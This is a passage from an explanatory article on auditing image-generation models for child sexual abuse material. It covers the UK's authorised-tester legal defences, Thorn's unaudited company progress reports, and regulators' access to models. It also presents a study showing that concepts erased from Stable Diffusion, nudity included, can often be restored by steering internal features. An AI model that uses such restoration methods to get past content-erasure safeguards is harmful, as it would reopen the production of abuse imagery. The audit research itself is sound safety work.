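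Britain has passed a law to allow direct testing. BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported the plan to let technology companies and child-safety charities become "authorised testers" and examine models before release. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State create defences for people authorised to test whether a technology can produce prohibited material. The defences can cover offences involving CSAM, intimate images and extreme pornography.

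The Act's power to create the scheme has been in force since 29 June 2026, but testers can't use the defence until the government makes regulations, and it doesn't appear to have made any so far. Parliament has to approve the regulations because, as the UK government explains, they would provide a defence to very serious offences. They can attach conditions and fees to an authorisation, and can make breaking a condition a crime punishable by a fine. Parliament won't then need to vote on each tester, which should let the government add or remove testers quickly.

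The same Act creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet, the offence targets people who optimise models for this purpose, not developers whose models others misuse. The offence had not come into force by August. Once it does, a researcher studying such a model will need the testing defence even to keep a copy.

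A working scheme would still leave the auditor with the statistical problem described above. Even if all 300 attempts in a test failed, the true success rate could still be 1%, which nobody would call safe for this category. Authorised testing is more useful for finding specific failures that a developer can fix, and for checking whether results on the stand-ins predict anything about the real material.

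### Company reports and regulators' access

The companies that signed Thorn's child-safety principles promised to stress-test their models throughout development for the ability to produce abuse material, "within the bounds of law", and to report their progress. Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic chose to report every three months, while Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI chose once a year.

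*Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2025), Thorn's third report, covers November 2024 to January 2025 and found that none of the three companies reporting quarterly was regularly stress-testing a model of its own. Civitai and Invoke said the commitment didn't apply because they host or run other people's models. Metaphysic, which builds models for film studios, had put data curation first and had run only two trial exercises. Portnoff rated Metaphysic's progress on the commitment "not started".

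Civitai's self-reported figures show outsiders how much its safeguards caught, but not how much got through. The company said it had detected 252,511 prompts that broke its child-safety rules, or 0.027% of all requests, which implies a total of about 935 million. It also said it had found 178 generated abuse images among its outputs. Both counts would rise if detection improved or if users behaved worse, so an increase alone wouldn't show which had happened.

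Civitai also reported an accuracy of 75% to 80% for its image detectors. Without the false-alarm rate, readers can't calculate how many pictures the detectors missed or wrongly flagged. At this volume, even a 1% false-alarm rate would send more than 9 million harmless pictures to human reviewers. Thorn says it did not audit or confirm anything the companies told it, so the reports are a record of commitments and claims.

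Regulators could check such claims if they had access to the models. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a report on advanced AI in general by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists "Lack of statutory powers for model access" among ten gaps in the rules, alongside independent verification of safety claims and stronger safeguards for irreversible releases. The new offence in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* includes a defence for the regulator Ofcom when it acts under its online-safety functions. The defence lets Ofcom possess a dangerous model but doesn't give it the power to make a company hand one over. If a model's weights are open, a regulator can download them like anyone else, although it still needs legal permission for the CSAM tests.

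### Probing what the model still represents

All the tests so far judge the images a model produces. A developer with access to the weights can also examine the model's internal activations as it generates an image, to check whether they still represent an erased concept.

Shi, Wei and colleagues try this in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (November 2026). They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a long list of features. Only a few features are active at once, with a maximum of 32 at each point in the picture in the published setup. Ideally, some of these features correspond to things a person would recognise, such as fur.

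The audit compares a generator before and after erasure. The researchers write pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a cat and a dog in the same street, and measure how much each feature responds to the difference. They train the autoencoder only on the original model, so that both models can be described with the same features. If a feature's average response is $\mu_N$ in the original and $\mu_E$ in the edited model, and both have the same sign, the share that survives is roughly

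$$\frac{\mu_E}{\mu_N}$$

with values above 1 counted as 1. A response that falls from 0.8 to 0.2 has a survival share of 0.25. The researchers then artificially restore about 30 of the most weakened features while the edited model draws, without changing its weights or the prompt. If the concept returns, and doesn't return when they adjust randomly chosen features by matching amounts, the edited model can still turn those internal signals into a picture.

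They tested six erasure methods on 13 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Of the 78 combinations, 67 were suitable for the audit, and the concept came back in 40 of them by the researchers' standard. The table gives the share of test pictures in which a detector found the erased concept again:

| Concept | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE | SPEED | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 74% | 10% | 76% | 72% | 62% |
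| Nudity | 71% | 48% | 59% | 74% | 77% |
| Pikachu | 9% | 3% | 0% | 21% | 6% |
| Monet's style | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Random features brought nudity back in at most 6% of pictures. Objects and nudity returned in 26 of 28 combinations, while artistic styles and copyrighted characters or logos returned in 14 of 39. This is a problem for content policies because the group that returned more often includes nudity, the concept that most developers care about erasing.

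The percentages are probably too high, because Shi and colleagues ran each audit in two versions, the table shows the better result, and they had seen some test results before they settled on a method. When they fixed everything in advance and generated new pictures from the UCE model to test for cats, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48, compared with none of 48 with random features. Detectors can also misclassify a patch of fur as a cat. People who judged a sample found a recognisable cat in the requested scene in 10 of 20 pictures, compared with 1 of 20 in the control. A small trial on the newer FLUX.1 Schnell, with a dog breed as the erased concept, gave 11 of 48, compared with 8 of 48 in the control, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

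A deeper objection is that the restored signals come from the original model. They can produce the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it, so a cat in the output may come from the supplied signals rather than from anything the edited model retains. Shi and colleagues accept this and leave open how much the edited model retains. The dog-picture test is more convincing on that question. A failed probe is also weak evidence that a concept is gone, since other features or strengths might have restored it. For Van Gogh, Monet and another painter, a cruder method that didn't select individual features brought back brushwork that the sparse probe mostly missed.

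The probe is most useful to a developer choosing between erasure methods that all pass the ordinary prompts. It requires both sets of weights, so customers and most outside auditors of hosted models cannot use it. For nudity, it needs no pictures of real people or search for prompts that defeat the edit, so a developer can run it at each checkpoint and investigate the versions in which the concept returns most often.
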